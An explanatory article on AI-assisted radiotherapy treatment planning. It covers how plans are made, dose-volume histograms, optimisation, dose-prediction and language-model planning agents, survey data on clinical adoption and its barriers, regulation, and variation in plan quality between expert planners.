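# AI radiotherapy planning: why clinics adopt it slowly, and the quality checks that would make it safe to use

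## How a radiotherapy plan is made, by hand and by AI

Radiotherapy treats cancer with ionising radiation, which damages the DNA of tumour cells and of the healthy tissue it passes through. About half of all cancer patients have a medical reason to receive it. In the most common form, the patient lies on a couch while a linear accelerator, a machine that produces high-energy X-rays, rotates around them. Two opposing rows of motorised tungsten leaves, called the multileaf collimator, slide in and out of the beam to shape it. The treatment plan specifies the machine's settings for that patient and the dose distribution they should produce. Dose is the energy that tissue absorbs per unit mass, measured in gray (Gy), where 1 Gy is one joule per kilogram.

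In AI radiotherapy planning, a model trained on data does part of the work of making that plan. The model may predict what dose is achievable, set the goals, or steer the software that works out the machine settings. A human specialist needs hours to plan a difficult case, while some newer systems need minutes. Even so, clinics have adopted AI planning more slowly than AI that outlines organs on a scan, partly because planning is a search for a good compromise and has no single right answer.

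### One patient, from scan to treatment

Head-and-neck cases are among the hardest to plan, because the salivary glands, larynx, jaw and spinal cord lie close to the tumour and some of them overlap the volume that needs treating. For a patient with cancer on the right side of the oropharynx, the part of the throat behind the mouth, radiation therapists begin with a CT scan taken in the position the patient will hold during treatment.

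The radiation oncologist, the physician in charge, then outlines the target on the scan, slice by slice. The target includes the visible tumour, areas that probably contain microscopic disease and, usually, a safety margin. *Fully Automated Treatment Planning for Head and Neck Radiotherapy* (McIntosh, Welch and colleagues, 2016) studied patients at a Toronto hospital where this margin was 5 mm in every direction. The oncologist or a planner also outlines the organs at risk, the healthy tissues whose dose must stay low.

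The Cleveland Clinic allows 12 to 36 business hours for this outlining, or contouring, according to *Using standardized workflows and quantitative data-driven management to reduce time interval* (Yu, LaHurd and colleagues, 2024). A business day there runs from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., so this is one to three working days. Some departments have colleagues review the outlines and the prescription before planning starts. *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* reports that one department that does this daily found something to change in 28% of cases.

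The prescription sets the dose to the target. The Toronto patients received 70 Gy to the tumour and the involved lymph nodes and 56 Gy to the node regions on both sides of the neck, spread over 35 sessions, or fractions. Some also received 63 Gy to suspicious nodes. The oncologist also sets goals for the organs at risk, some much stricter than others. *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists these goals for one patient at Duke University. The hard maximum was 45 Gy for the spinal cord with a 5 mm margin, 25 Gy for the brainstem and 70 Gy for the jaw. The physician wanted a median dose of 16 Gy to the left parotid, a salivary gland, and 30 to 35 Gy to the right one. For the pharynx, the only instruction was to minimise the dose.

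The case now goes to a dosimetrist, who makes the plan with treatment planning software. Most head-and-neck plans are intensity-modulated, meaning the beam's strength varies across its width. Many use a variant called VMAT, in which the machine keeps rotating and reshaping the beam while it irradiates. In the survey *A snapshot of medical physics practice patterns*, no respondent expected an intensity-modulated plan within one day; 30% expected it within two days, 34% within three and 36% within four.

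The oncologist reviews the finished plan and either approves it or sends it back. Each review is short; *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* reports around ten minutes for a brain tumour. A medical physicist then checks the plan and chart, which takes 15 to 45 minutes at the Cleveland Clinic. Physics staff also run the plan on the machine, replacing the patient with a phantom, a dummy fitted with detectors. This delivery check tests whether the machine will produce the planned dose, so a mediocre plan can pass it easily. The therapists check the chart once more before the first session.

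Yu and colleagues found a median of six days between scan and first treatment for head-and-neck patients in most years, and eventually nine in ten started within nine days. *An operational key performance indicator framework and reference data* reports an average of 8.5 business days from scan to scheduling at a proton-therapy centre. Physicians' work took 42% of that time, dosimetry 41% and physics 17%. If that split is at all typical, software that planned instantly would remove about two fifths of the wait, and people would still need the rest to draw, review and check.

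### Reading a dose-volume histogram

A finished plan contains a dose for every voxel, a small block of tissue a few millimetres across. Nobody can judge so many numbers directly, so planners condense them into a dose-volume histogram (DVH). It has one curve for each structure, showing what share of the structure receives at least a given dose. The table below gives a few points from the curves of an invented but realistic plan with a prescription of 70 Gy.

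| Dose of at least | Target | Left parotid | Spinal cord |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gy | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| 20 Gy | 100% | 45% | 55% |
| 30 Gy | 100% | 28% | 20% |
| 40 Gy | 100% | 17% | 1% |
| 45 Gy | 100% | 14% | 0% |
| 60 Gy | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| 68 Gy | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| 70 Gy | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The target column reaches 95% at 68 Gy. This is the D95, the dose that at least 95% of the target receives. *Learning the Dose Manifold* (Boyer-Chammard, Vauclin and colleagues, 2026) applies the common rule that D95 must exceed 95% of the prescription. Here that threshold is 66.5 Gy, so the plan passes. The parotid's D50, its median dose, is about 18 Gy. Its V30, the share of the gland that receives 30 Gy or more, is 28%. Its mean dose, the area under the curve, is roughly 23 Gy. For the spinal cord, only the highest doses matter much, because damage at one level can disable everything below it.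 In this plan, no part of the cord reaches 45 Gy.

A DVH does not show where in a structure the dose falls. Two plans can have identical curves even if one has its hottest spot in the middle of the tumour and the other has it at the edge, against the jaw. Planners therefore also scroll through the dose on the scan. Automated methods that use only DVHs share this limitation of DVHs.

### What the planner is optimising

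Planning software works backwards from the desired dose to the machine settings. The physician states clinical goals, and the planner translates them into a mathematical function for the software to minimise, as *A hyperparameter-tuning approach to automated inverse planning* (2021) describes the division of labour. In its general form the problem is

$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; \sum_{k} w_k \, f_k\big(d(x)\big)$$

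Here $x$ stands for the machine settings, $\mathcal{X}$ for the settings the machine can physically execute, and $d(x)$ for the dose in each voxel. Each $f_k$ is a penalty for missing one goal, and $w_k$ is its weight. The penalties are usually squared differences. For a target voxel with a prescription of 70 Gy, the penalty is $(d_i - 70)^2$, which grows with both underdose and overdose. For a voxel in an organ with a limit $t$, it is $\max(0,\, d_i - t)^2$, which is zero unless the dose exceeds the limit. Some formulations penalize underdose and overdose of the target separately because their clinical consequences differ.

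The weights are where the difficulty sits. Suppose that part of the parotid overlaps the target, and look at one voxel in the overlap, with a prescription of 70 Gy and a limit of 26 Gy for the gland. Taken alone, the two penalties balance at

$$d = \frac{70\,w_T + 26\,w_P}{w_T + w_P}$$

With equal weights, the voxel receives 48 Gy, which is too little to treat the tumour and still harmful to the gland. Weighting the target 10 to 1 over the gland raises the dose to 66 Gy, and reaching 66.5 Gy takes a ratio of nearly 12 to 1. That ratio does not appear in the physician's goals. In a real plan, every beam that reaches this voxel also crosses others, so changing one weight shifts dose throughout the neck, and weights that suit one patient may fail in the next.

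So planners guess at weights and limits, run the optimiser, look at the DVHs, change something and run it again. *Inverse Optimization* (2015) calls the choice of objectives and weights a major challenge and says that practice relies on trial and error. Its model of a single prostate plan had 18 objectives to weigh.

Experience helps, partly because the software has quirks. Yang and colleagues report that in Eclipse, a widely used planning system made by Varian, planners have to enter a lower dose limit than the one they want. The penalty grows with the square of the excess dose, so as the dose nears the limit, each further reduction lowers the penalty by less, and competing goals keep the dose somewhere above the limit.

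The loop between planner and software sits inside a second loop, between the planner and the people who judge the plan. *Towards Human-Centric Intelligent Treatment Planning for Radiation Therapy* (Jafar and Jia, 2025) reports that the first loop takes hours per plan and that the second can extend the work to days or longer in complex cases. Nobody knows beforehand what the best achievable plan for a patient looks like, so the planner stops when time runs out or the plan seems good enough. Two competent planners may well settle on different plans.

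### Two different jobs for AI

AI contouring and AI planning are easily confused because vendors and reviews often discuss them together. A contouring model takes the scan and returns outlines of the organs and targets. A planning model takes the scan, the outlines and the prescription, and returns a dose, a set of goals or a finished plan. Chow (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in radiation treatment planning*, calls automated contouring the most mature and widely adopted use of AI in this field, though it works better for well-defined organs than for head-and-neck targets, which take clinical judgement to outline.

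A reviewer can compare a contour with the scan and see that it cuts through the parotid, but a plan that gives the parotid 5 Gy more than necessary looks like any other plan. Contouring errors also affect planning, because a planning model uses the outlines it is given. If an outline is wrong, the model optimizes the plan for the wrong shape.

### Scripts, templates and knowledge-based planning

The simplest automated planning uses templates and scripts without machine learning, so it is not AI planning. A template stores a standard set of beams, objectives and weights for one kind of case. A script carries out the steps a planner would otherwise click through, including repeated rounds of optimisation. *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* reports three years of use in 1,000 head-and-neck patients, with each plan ready in under an hour. For craniospinal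 irradiation, which covers the brain and the whole spine, the scripts in *Automated contouring, treatment planning, and quality assurance for VMAT craniospinal irradiation (VMAT-CSI)* cut contouring and planning from five or six hours to between one and two. Templates and scripts work less well for unusual anatomy because nobody wrote rules for it.

Knowledge-based planning replaces the fixed goals with goals fitted to the patient. The software uses a library of good past plans for one type of tumour. For each organ, it computes geometric features, such as the organ's position relative to the target, and a statistical model links these features to the organ's dose-volume histogram (DVH) in those plans. For a new patient, the model predicts a range for each organ's DVH and turns it into objectives. The ordinary optimiser then uses these objectives to produce a plan, which a planner may still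 adjust.

RapidPlan, a Varian product, is the best-known system of this kind. Gao, Arberet and colleagues, who work for Varian and its parent company Siemens Healthineers, list its limits in *Demo* (2025): clinics typically train it on dozens of plans, often have to build their own models to reflect local habits, and get predictions without spatial detail. A planner who wants less dose at one edge of an organ must still draw an extra structure there and set its objective by hand.

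### Predicting the dose, then reproducing it

Deep learning removed the spatial limit by predicting the dose in every voxel. The standard tool is the U-Net, a neural network first designed for outlining structures in medical images. It takes the CT scan, the target outlines and the organ outlines as three-dimensional grids. The first half of the network shrinks the grids in stages, so that each remaining cell summarises a larger region. This lets the network relate distant structures, for example the tumour and the opposite parotid. The second half expands the result to full size and outputs one dose value per voxel, while shortcuts between the halves carry over fine detail that the shrinking would lose. In training, an algorithm compares the predicted dose with the dose of a plan that clinicians used and adjusts the network to reduce the difference, over a few hundred patients or more.

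A predicted dose is not yet a deliverable plan. It contains no leaf positions, no beam angles and no radiation output, and the network may predict a pattern that no arrangement of beams could produce. A second step, dose mimicking, has to find machine settings whose real dose comes as close as possible to the prediction. Boyer-Chammard and colleagues write it, in slightly simplified form, as

$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; \sum_{s \in \text{organs}} \frac{w_s}{|s|} \sum_{i \in s} \max\big(0,\; d_i(x) - \hat{d}_i\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{s \in \text{targets}} \frac{w_s}{|s|} \sum_{i \in s} \big(d_i(x) - p_s\big)^2 \;+\; R(x)$$

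where $\hat{d}_i$ is the predicted dose in voxel $i$, $p_s$ the prescribed dose of a target and $|s|$ the number of voxels in a structure. In the organs the prediction acts as a ceiling: the optimiser pays for every voxel that exceeds it and nothing for one that stays below. The targets follow the prescription directly, so an error in the prediction cannot lower the dose the optimiser aims for in the tumour. The last term, $R(x)$, discourages ragged beam shapes and excessive radiation output.

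This is the same problem the planner solves by hand, except that a model now sets the limit for each voxel based on the patient's anatomy. The weights still have to be set, but they need much less attention. McIntosh and colleagues, the first to turn a voxel-wise prediction into a deliverable plan, used one set of weights for all their patients. Their predictor was built from decision trees, and the whole process took 12 to 13 minutes per plan. In 12 test patients, the automated plans met more of the clinical criteria than the original plans in seven cases and the same number in four.

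The dose in a finished plan can differ from the dose the AI predicted. *Automatic radiotherapy planning for deliverable plans using deep learning dose prediction* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a method on cervical and endometrial cancer cases that works with ordinary commercial software, most of which cannot import a predicted dose as a goal. The method divides the prediction into nested shells, each covering a step of 1 Gy, and loads them as if they were organs, each with its own dose limit. For the 22 patients with VMAT plans, the network predicted that 99.1% of the 45 Gy target would receive its full dose. The automatic plans achieved 97.3%, about the same as the clinical plans. They spared the small intestine more than predicted, with 13.5% of it receiving 30 Gy or more instead of 18.2%.

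A dose prediction that is too low causes more trouble than one that is too high, because it sets the optimiser a goal it cannot reach. An accurate prediction also does not guarantee a good plan. In OpenKBP-Opt, an international comparison of planning pipelines cited by Boyer-Chammard and colleagues, the quality of the predictions correlated only moderately with the quality of the plans, between 0.5 and 0.62.

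### Models with adjustable preferences

A U-Net trained in this way returns one dose per patient, although several different plans may be acceptable for the same anatomy. If some past planners favoured the parotid and others the target, the network learns something like the average of the two. The average blurs the steep fall in dose at the edge of the target, and it may match nobody's preference. (Training on past plans has further drawbacks, which come from disagreement among the planners themselves.)

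Generative models, the family that also produces synthetic images, offer a way round this. The one that Boyer-Chammard and colleagues built is a diffusion model. In training it receives clinical dose distributions, compressed into a compact code and overlaid with random noise, and learns to recover the original. To make a prediction it starts from pure noise and removes it in 20 steps, guided by the scan, the outlines and the prescription. The adjustable part is a comparison that the software makes at each step. It estimates the dose with and without a given piece of information and then exaggerates the difference:

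$$\tilde{d} = \hat{d}_{\text{scan}} + s_T\big(\hat{d}_{\text{scan, target}} - \hat{d}_{\text{scan}}\big) + s_O\big(\hat{d}_{\text{scan, target, organs}} - \hat{d}_{\text{scan, target}}\big)$$

(The real calculation runs on the compressed code and has a third factor for the scan.) Increasing $s_T$ gives the target outlines more influence, and increasing $s_O$ does the same for the organ outlines. Raising $s_O$ from 1.4 to 4.0 lowered the predicted near-maximum dose to the spinal cord by 0.82 Gy and the mean parotid dose by 0.48 Gy, but it also lowered D99, the dose that 99% of the target receives, by 0.53 Gy. The control therefore works within a fairly narrow range, and its inventors acknowledge that clinicians may find the factors hard to interpret on their own.

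The diffusion model was no more accurate overall than MedNeXt, a conventional network trained on the same patients. Its median error was 1.18 Gy per voxel, against 1.16 Gy for MedNeXt. However, MedNeXt had systematic errors on three of seven clinical measures, while the diffusion model had none. Median planning time was 15.2 minutes. After dose mimicking, the plans for 30 patients had a D95 0.57 Gy lower than the clinical plans, and mean parotid doses 2.4 Gy lower on the left and 4.1 Gy lower on the right. It is unknown how much of that gain came from the predictor and how much from the optimiser, because nobody ran the same optimiser with a different predictor.

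Gao and colleagues built the preferences into the training instead. Their model has sliders for how even the target dose should be and how much each organ should be spared. During training the sliders take random values, and the model is penalised when its predicted dose does not match them. Software then converts the predicted dose into objectives for Eclipse, which makes the deliverable plan. For one patient, moving the sliders from target evenness towards organ sparing lowered the mean dose in the final plan from 16.3 to 14.6 Gy for the spinal cord and from 23.4 to 22.0 Gy for the parotid on the tumour side. The mean dose to the lips rose slightly, from 13.4 to 13.8 Gy.

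### Language-model agents at the controls

The newest approach keeps the existing planning software and automates the operator's work. Earlier versions used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts objectives by trial and error over many practice cases and receives a numerical reward for better plans. Since about 2024, researchers have used large language models for this work. The planning system still computes the dose and keeps the plan within the treatment machine's limits, so the result is a plan in the usual format and there is no gap between prediction and plan.

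Yang and colleagues connected GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to Eclipse through its programming interface and gave it no past plans to learn from. In each round, a script extracts the DVH values and current penalties, and a small calculator works out how far each organ is from its goal. The language model receives these figures and the history of all earlier rounds, writes out its reasoning and proposes new limits. Eclipse then runs the optimiser again. In the Duke case with the unspecified pharynx, the model first set a median dose limit of 45 Gy for that organ and tightened it when the dose responded well. It also lowered the jaw limit to 58 Gy, but the actual dose stayed at around 70 Gy and the penalty rose sharply, so the model relaxed the limit to protect the target. The case took under five minutes.

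Across 20 patients, the median dose to the pharynx averaged 39.9 Gy, compared with 47.5 Gy in the clinical plans, and the dose to the left parotid fell from 22.7 to 19.2 Gy. The maximum dose to the brainstem was 2.4 Gy higher. Some of the parotid improvement occurred because physicians had sometimes set no numerical dose goal for a gland that overlapped the target, so the human planners had concentrated on other organs.

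The result depended heavily on the planning expertise written into the prompt. When the researchers removed the advice about how the optimiser behaves, including sensible ranges for the limits, the dose to the pharynx rose to 49.2 Gy and the dose to the left parotid to 23.2 Gy, both slightly worse than in the clinical plans. *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning using a human-in-the-loop reasoning large language model agent* (2025) tested a reasoning model on 41 patients with small brain targets treated with high, tightly focused doses, and found it equal to human planners on all the main dose measures.

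*An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (Wang, Xiao and Chang, 2026) describes a system for the second loop, in which the physician sends a plan back with a remark. A reinforcement-learning program first makes five plans for the patient. The physician then types a request, for instance to spare an organ more without losing target coverage. A language model looks up the current plan's objectives and results and searches the other four plans for one that comes closer to the request. It then works out which objectives account for the difference and proposes changes, which take effect only after the user confirms them.

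Off-the-shelf language models did this poorly. Their proposals sounded sensible but were often far too aggressive or had no effect, and improving one part of the plan made it worse for other organs. Further training on 42 hand-made examples improved the trade-offs, but the test set had only eight requests, too few to tell how often such an agent still gets a plan wrong.

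## How widely AI planning is used, and what clinics say holds it back

Surveys from several countries differ a good deal on how far AI planning lags behind AI contouring, partly because they define planning differently.

*ROECSG report* (Sohn, Knill and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a study group on education in radiation oncology, gives the most recent American figures. Of the 80 people who answered between July and November 2025, mostly radiation oncologists and medical physicists, 68 used AI. Of these, 60 (88.2%) used it for contouring and 16 (23.5%) for planning. One respondent in five therefore planned with AI. The true share in the profession is probably lower, because Sohn and colleagues recruited through a medical physics mailing list and QR codes at a professional meeting, which favours people already interested in AI. Anyone with the link could answer, so the response rate is unknown.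 Most users (41 of 68) said that AI only automated tasks and did not influence clinical judgement, and three said that it drove clinical decisions.

*A Japanese national survey on IMRT/SBRT in 2023* (Saito, Ozawa and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a national count. The survey went to all 880 facilities with suitable machines in the winter of 2023–24, and 405 answered the part for physicists and technologists. Of 296 replies to a question about knowledge-based or AI tools for high-precision treatments, 6.1% reported using them to optimise plans, 15.9% to contour and 80.7% for neither. Scripts were twice as common for optimisation, at 12.2%. The replies are now almost three years old, and the share using knowledge-based or AI tools has probably grown from this low starting point.

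The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Oncology Census 2025* has answers from every cancer centre in the UK, so self-selection does not skew its figures. According to its summary, nearly 80% of centres use AI for "radiotherapy treatment planning". However, the College's *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* explains that this means software that outlines tumours and organs. The census gives no figure for software that generates plans. The next most common use of AI, at 35% of centres, is quality assurance and checking plans.

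The gap looks narrower in the Netherlands. For *Pathways towards AI implementation in Radiotherapy*, Vroegindeweij, Heising and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff at 18 centres. Eleven had successfully introduced automated contouring, and seven had successfully introduced automated planning. Some of the planning systems may follow rules rather than use a learned model. The number of centres is also a little uncertain, because *Decoding AI adoption in radiotherapy*, apparently an earlier account of the same project, describes 18 interviews at eight centres.

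*Global spotlight editorial* (Kovalchuk, Court and colleagues, 2026) consists of interviews with three experts, including Jianrong Dai, a medical physicist at the national cancer hospital in Beijing. In the year before his interview, AI contoured the targets and organs of all 11,519 patients there, and physicians corrected the outlines where necessary. AI planning was used for 1,584 of them (13.8%), all with head-and-neck or lung cancer, and the model only proposed the optimiser's initial goals. Dai's group builds its own models and has worked on AI planning since 2018, so a lack of money, expertise or goodwill can hardly explain the difference, and something about planning itself must account for much of it.

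Automated contouring has not always been more widely used than automated planning. Petragallo, Bardach and colleagues (2022), in *Barriers and facilitators to clinical implementation of radiotherapy treatment planning automation*, surveyed 34 dosimetrists in California in 2020 and 2021. Twenty-four of them used automated contouring less than once a week, while 14 used automated planning at least weekly. Their most common planning tool only added small extra fields to simple beams to even out the dose. Most of those who used automated contouring still had older software that copied outlines from a library of past patients, and 30 of the 34 said they would use automated contouring more if it were more accurate. Deep learning has since made it more accurate, and clinics adopted it within a few years. The profession is evidently willing to change quickly when a tool saves time and its mistakes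 are easy to see.

### Clinics that already plan with AI

*AI maakt behandelplannen radiotherapie in Catharina Ziekenhuis* (2026), an article in the Dutch trade publication Skipr, describes how the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven uses AI to draft complete plans, each of which a clinician checks. A breast-cancer plan there takes about 85 minutes on average, which Eva Beek, a researcher at the hospital, says AI can cut to 20 to 25 minutes. Since the average is still so high, the hospital presumably makes many of its breast-cancer plans by hand. The AI drafts are acceptable without changes for roughly 70 to 86% of patients, some of whom could start treatment up to two days earlier.

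The Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based system from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, does contouring and treatment planning. Its project leader, Laurence Court, reports early clinical use in South Africa. The system also supplied the plans for ARCHERY, a trial that enrolled more than 1,000 patients in India, South Africa, Jordan and Malaysia, according to DI Europe's *AI Tool Generates Radiotherapy Plans for Cervical and Prostate Cancer*. Automated planning without machine learning has a longer record. *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* covers its use in 1,000 consecutive patients.

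These examples show that a clinic can use automated planning in its daily work, but they are rather selective. Catharina's best figures are for breast cancer, Beijing limits its models to two tumour sites, and the scripted plans were all for the head and neck. Stefania Pallotta, an Italian physicist whom Kovalchuk and colleagues also interviewed, says that automated planning fits best in departments with highly standardised work and less well in those with a complicated mix of patients. A clinic that routinely plans with AI may therefore still plan most of its patients another way.

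### Doubts that better checks could reduce

Forty-two people in the American survey described barriers to deeper use of AI in their own words. Their answers concerned AI in general, so they apply only partly to planning. Sixteen (38%) wanted to understand how the software reaches its results. Thirteen (31%) raised validation and quality assurance, particularly how to set benchmarks for a system that keeps learning. Twelve mentioned gaps in training, ten mentioned over-reliance and loss of skill, and seven mentioned regulation, including liability and payment.

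The wishes for transparency and validation overlap more than they seem to. A physicist can test a finished plan without knowing how the model produced it, because other software can recalculate the dose. If a good plan-quality check showed that no better plan was achievable for the patient, many people would probably care less about how the model works. An explanation would still help predict the kinds of patients for whom the model will fail.

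Petragallo and colleagues found that 14 of the 34 dosimetrists did not believe automated plans were as good as manual ones, and 15 said automated planning took longer than starting from scratch. Only ten had more confidence in the automated plans. Among those who had used knowledge-based planning, 38.5% worried that it could lead to treatment errors, compared with 21.4% of those who had used the simpler tool for adding fields. The sample is tiny and the software is old. Still, a clinic can settle most of these doubts by measurement, and a planner who could see how much avoidable dose an automated plan left would know when to step in.

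Commissioning is another burden, which ready-made test cases and agreed pass marks could reduce because each clinic would no longer have to devise its own. Pallotta names the time it takes among the main reasons Italian centres leave automated planning unused, especially knowledge-based planning, which needs extensive training and validation. Her 2021 study found that nearly half of Italian centres had access to automation but only about a third used it on patients. Commissioning can be slow even without AI. When Saito and colleagues asked Japanese facilities how much extra time they had needed to commission intensity-modulated treatment itself, the most common answer was 60 to 90 days, and 44% of facilities had brought in outside help.

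Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between people who used AI and people who did not, so distrust may not be what keeps non-users away. The comparison is weak because it included only 12 non-users, but ten of them intended to adopt AI within a year. Across all 80 respondents, trust averaged 3.55 on a six-point scale, and it correlated about as strongly with perceived time savings (0.57) as with understanding of the technology (0.51). A check that made planning safer but much slower could well lose as many users as it gained. In British centres that already use AI for quality assurance and plan checks, 78% of the heads of service saw no change in their workload.

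### Obstacles that checks would leave in place

A plan that fails a check has to be fixed, and users have found automated plans frustrating to fix. Of the 34 Californian dosimetrists, 21 (62%) said they would use automated planning more if the plans were easier to modify. Someone who has built a plan by hand knows which objective limits the dose to the spinal cord and what will happen if it is loosened, but someone who receives a finished plan has to work this out first, sometimes from objectives that no human would have chosen. Solving this requires planning software that lets people edit the result in familiar terms, because checks don't make plans easier to modify.

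Vroegindeweij and colleagues found that successful integration of AI, for both contouring and planning, was associated with reliable and transparent software, trained and engaged staff, clear governance and a smooth connection to existing systems. Centres that lacked one of these had disrupted workflows, resistant clinicians or dependence on a vendor. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* illustrates the risk of vendor dependence. It followed eight departments of England's National Health Service, several of which had to replace their contouring software after its maker, Mirada, left the market. One department had used three different tools in three consecutive years. If a planning system were withdrawn in the same way, the clinic would have to repeat its commissioning with the replacement, however good its checks were.

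Licences cost money, and access to them is uneven. About a quarter of Petragallo and colleagues' respondents, mostly from outside academic hospitals, formed a distinct group who all said they would be more likely to use automated planning if their clinic bought it and if they had more support from a supervisor or physicist. Among the other respondents, only 37% said this about buying the software and 25% about support. The group was only about nine people, so the percentages are imprecise, but the pattern is believable. In Britain, even automated contouring still depends on special funding. The Royal College of Radiologists asked the government for £15–20 million to extend it nationwide in its *RCR briefing on autocontouring for radiotherapy* (2025), and a respondent quoted in Radiotherapy UK's *Threadbare radiotherapy leaving patients at risk* called such tools underfunded.

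How health systems pay for treatment also matters. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI Radiotherapy Planning* (2026) lists payment incentives among the obstacles to faster treatment, alongside shortages of staff and infrastructure. A hospital that earns nothing extra for a quicker or better plan has to pay the licence fee from other funds. Payment matters for quality checks too. When Saito and colleagues asked 268 Japanese facilities why they did not verify the dose during the course of treatment, three in five said they had no equipment for it, two in five lacked the time, and a quarter cited the lack of an insurance fee.

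Staff shortages are the best reason to automate planning, but they also leave nobody free to introduce it. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that the UK has 17% fewer consultant clinical oncologists than it needs. Only 15% of heads of service say they have enough other staff, such as physicists, radiographers and nurses, and 98% say that shortages leave too little time to improve the service. In Japan, fewer than three in ten respondents could set aside enough working hours for training. A short-staffed department may know that an AI planner would save it time next year but still be unable to release a physicist for the several weeks needed to introduce it.

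Some planners are also reluctant to give up the work. Twenty of the Californian dosimetrists disliked automated planning because they enjoy optimising plans, 21 feared for the job market, and 19 thought that routine automation could erode their skills. Nearly half of the 163 respondents to *Contouring in transition*, a survey in German-speaking countries, worried that automated contouring would weaken trainees' grasp of anatomy. Court and Pallotta both expect the work to shift from making plans to reviewing them. It may well do so, but a reviewer who has never planned a difficult neck case will find it harder to see what an automated plan has missed. Better software checks could compensate for some of this loss of skill, but they could also speed it up if people came to rely on them.

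### Approval and liability

The United States regulates planning software as a medical device. Most such products reach the market through 510(k) clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires the manufacturer to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Radiation Planning Assistant has this clearance. Updates are more difficult for AI than for ordinary software because retraining a model can change its output for every patient. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes, so that the manufacturer can make them without a new application each time.

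In the European Union, planning software comes under the Medical Device Regulation, which generally requires an independent body to assess it. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI in devices that need such an assessment. These duties were originally due to begin in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year. Neither US clearance nor EU certification shows how well a model will plan for a particular hospital's patients and machines, so hospitals in both places still need to test it locally.

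*Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, a study of health professionals' experience with automated contouring, notes that the oncologist remains responsible for evaluating and approving all contours and the plan. But with a fully automated plan, nobody has worked through the compromises by hand before it reaches the oncologist. A record of independent checks would help a physician show that they had taken reasonable care, but it would not settle how a court should divide the blame between hospital and manufacturer if the model was at fault. Only seven of the 42 written answers in the American survey mentioned regulation, so legal uncertainty probably holds American clinics back less than doubts about the software do.

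### What waiting costs in rich and poor health systems

Some hesitation is sensible even at clinics with enough money and staff. Radiation treatment is irreversible, and some of the damage appears only years later. A fault in a model can recur in every similar case until somebody notices, whereas a planner's mistake usually affects one patient. The evidence is also thinner than the volume of research suggests. Joseph Harms, a participant in the 2026 debate *Parallel/Opposed*, found more than 18,000 search results on automated planning since 2018, but he describes prospective data on AI-driven systems as "relatively sparse". A well-staffed clinic that waits for more evidence can keep planning by hand and mainly loses working time.

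This reasoning weakens as planners become scarcer. Over half of British heads of service say patients' conditions have worsened because staff shortages delayed their treatment. Mainland China had 4,172 physicists and dosimetrists in 2019 for about 1.26 million radiotherapy patients a year, or about 300 patients each. Dai expects AI planning to matter most in low- and middle-income countries, where such shortages are common.

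The obstacles there are more basic. *Barriers and Facilitators of Implementing Automated Radiotherapy Planning* (McGinnis, Ning and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 30 professionals in Botswana, South Africa, Tanzania and Guatemala, taken after a teaching session on the Radiation Planning Assistant. Around four in five expected unreliable internet to be a problem, and more than half were concerned about subscription fees. The developers had first planned to install the system in each clinic, but made it web-based because installation and servicing would have cost too much. Hospitals therefore have to send it patients' scans, and half of the respondents foresaw administrative difficulties over patient information. A third saw the quality of the results as a barrier, and only 13% thought the software would be hard to use. 60% thought their clinic could begin using it straight away, and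 80% within two years. These answers may be on the generous side, because all the respondents had just sat through an hour's introduction designed to show the system at work, and several of the researchers had helped to develop it.

Court's main worry is that AI will mostly benefit hospitals that already provide good care. Dai gives a technical reason this might happen. A planning model normally works only for the type of tumour and the treatment technique on which its developers trained it, so a clinic with older machines may be unable to use a model from a wealthy hospital. Dai suggests that developers could adapt the model with the clinic's own data, but a physicist qualified in clinical AI would then have to commission the result, and the clinics that most need automated planning are the least likely to employ such a physicist.

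## Why experts disagree about good plans, and what that does to AI

A planning model learns from plans people made, so it picks up their preferences as well as their mistakes. How much this matters depends on how much competent planners' plans differ, and why.

### One patient, 125 plans

Nelms, Robinson and colleagues (2012), in *Variation in external beam treatment plan quality*, gave planners the same prostate case. Each planner received the same CT scan, with the target and organs already outlined so that the contours wouldn't vary. They also received the exact scoring formula, which combined 14 measures and represented an imaginary physician's wishes. The planners used their own clinics' software and submitted the best plan they could make. Nelms and colleagues accepted 125 of the 140 submissions.

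The scores varied widely, although every planner was given the same goal. Neither the planning software nor the planner's education and certification made a significant difference, and fixed beams did about as well as rotating ones. The planner's years of experience and confidence had almost no correlation with the score. Nelms and colleagues attribute the spread to "planner skill", but that label covers any variation that the factors they measured didn't explain. Some of that variation may have come from differences in effort, since no real patient was waiting for these plans.

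The evidence on planners' experience is mixed. The review *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* also cites a study by Batumalai and colleagues in which more experienced planners produced better plans. An older comparison between centres, *IMRT treatment planning* (2005), concluded that nearly all systems of the time could achieve comparable doses if the goals were clear in advance. However, only one of its eleven plans met every dose objective. Six missed some but were still clinically acceptable, and four could not reach the objectives.

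### Preference or shortfall

The formula in the prostate exercise defined a good plan, but real physicians have no such formula and weigh the organs differently from one another. Jafar and Jia note that a plan can meet standard guidelines and still be rejected because of one physician's preferences. In *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment*, Cagni, Botti and colleagues (2021) studied how judgments of plans differed among oncologists and physicists in one Italian department.

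Suppose three plans for one patient treat the tumour equally well and differ only in the mean dose to the parotid glands. Plan A gives the left gland 20 Gy and the right gland 30 Gy. Plan B reverses these doses. Plan C gives both glands 32 Gy. The choice between A and B is a matter of preference, because each spares one gland at the other's expense. Nobody has a reason to choose C, because A and B both give each gland a lower dose.

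In practice, the planner who produced C does not know that A and B exist. The physician sees only C, finds that it meets the limits and approves it. Better communication could resolve a difference in preference, but showing that a plan falls short requires an estimate of what was achievable.

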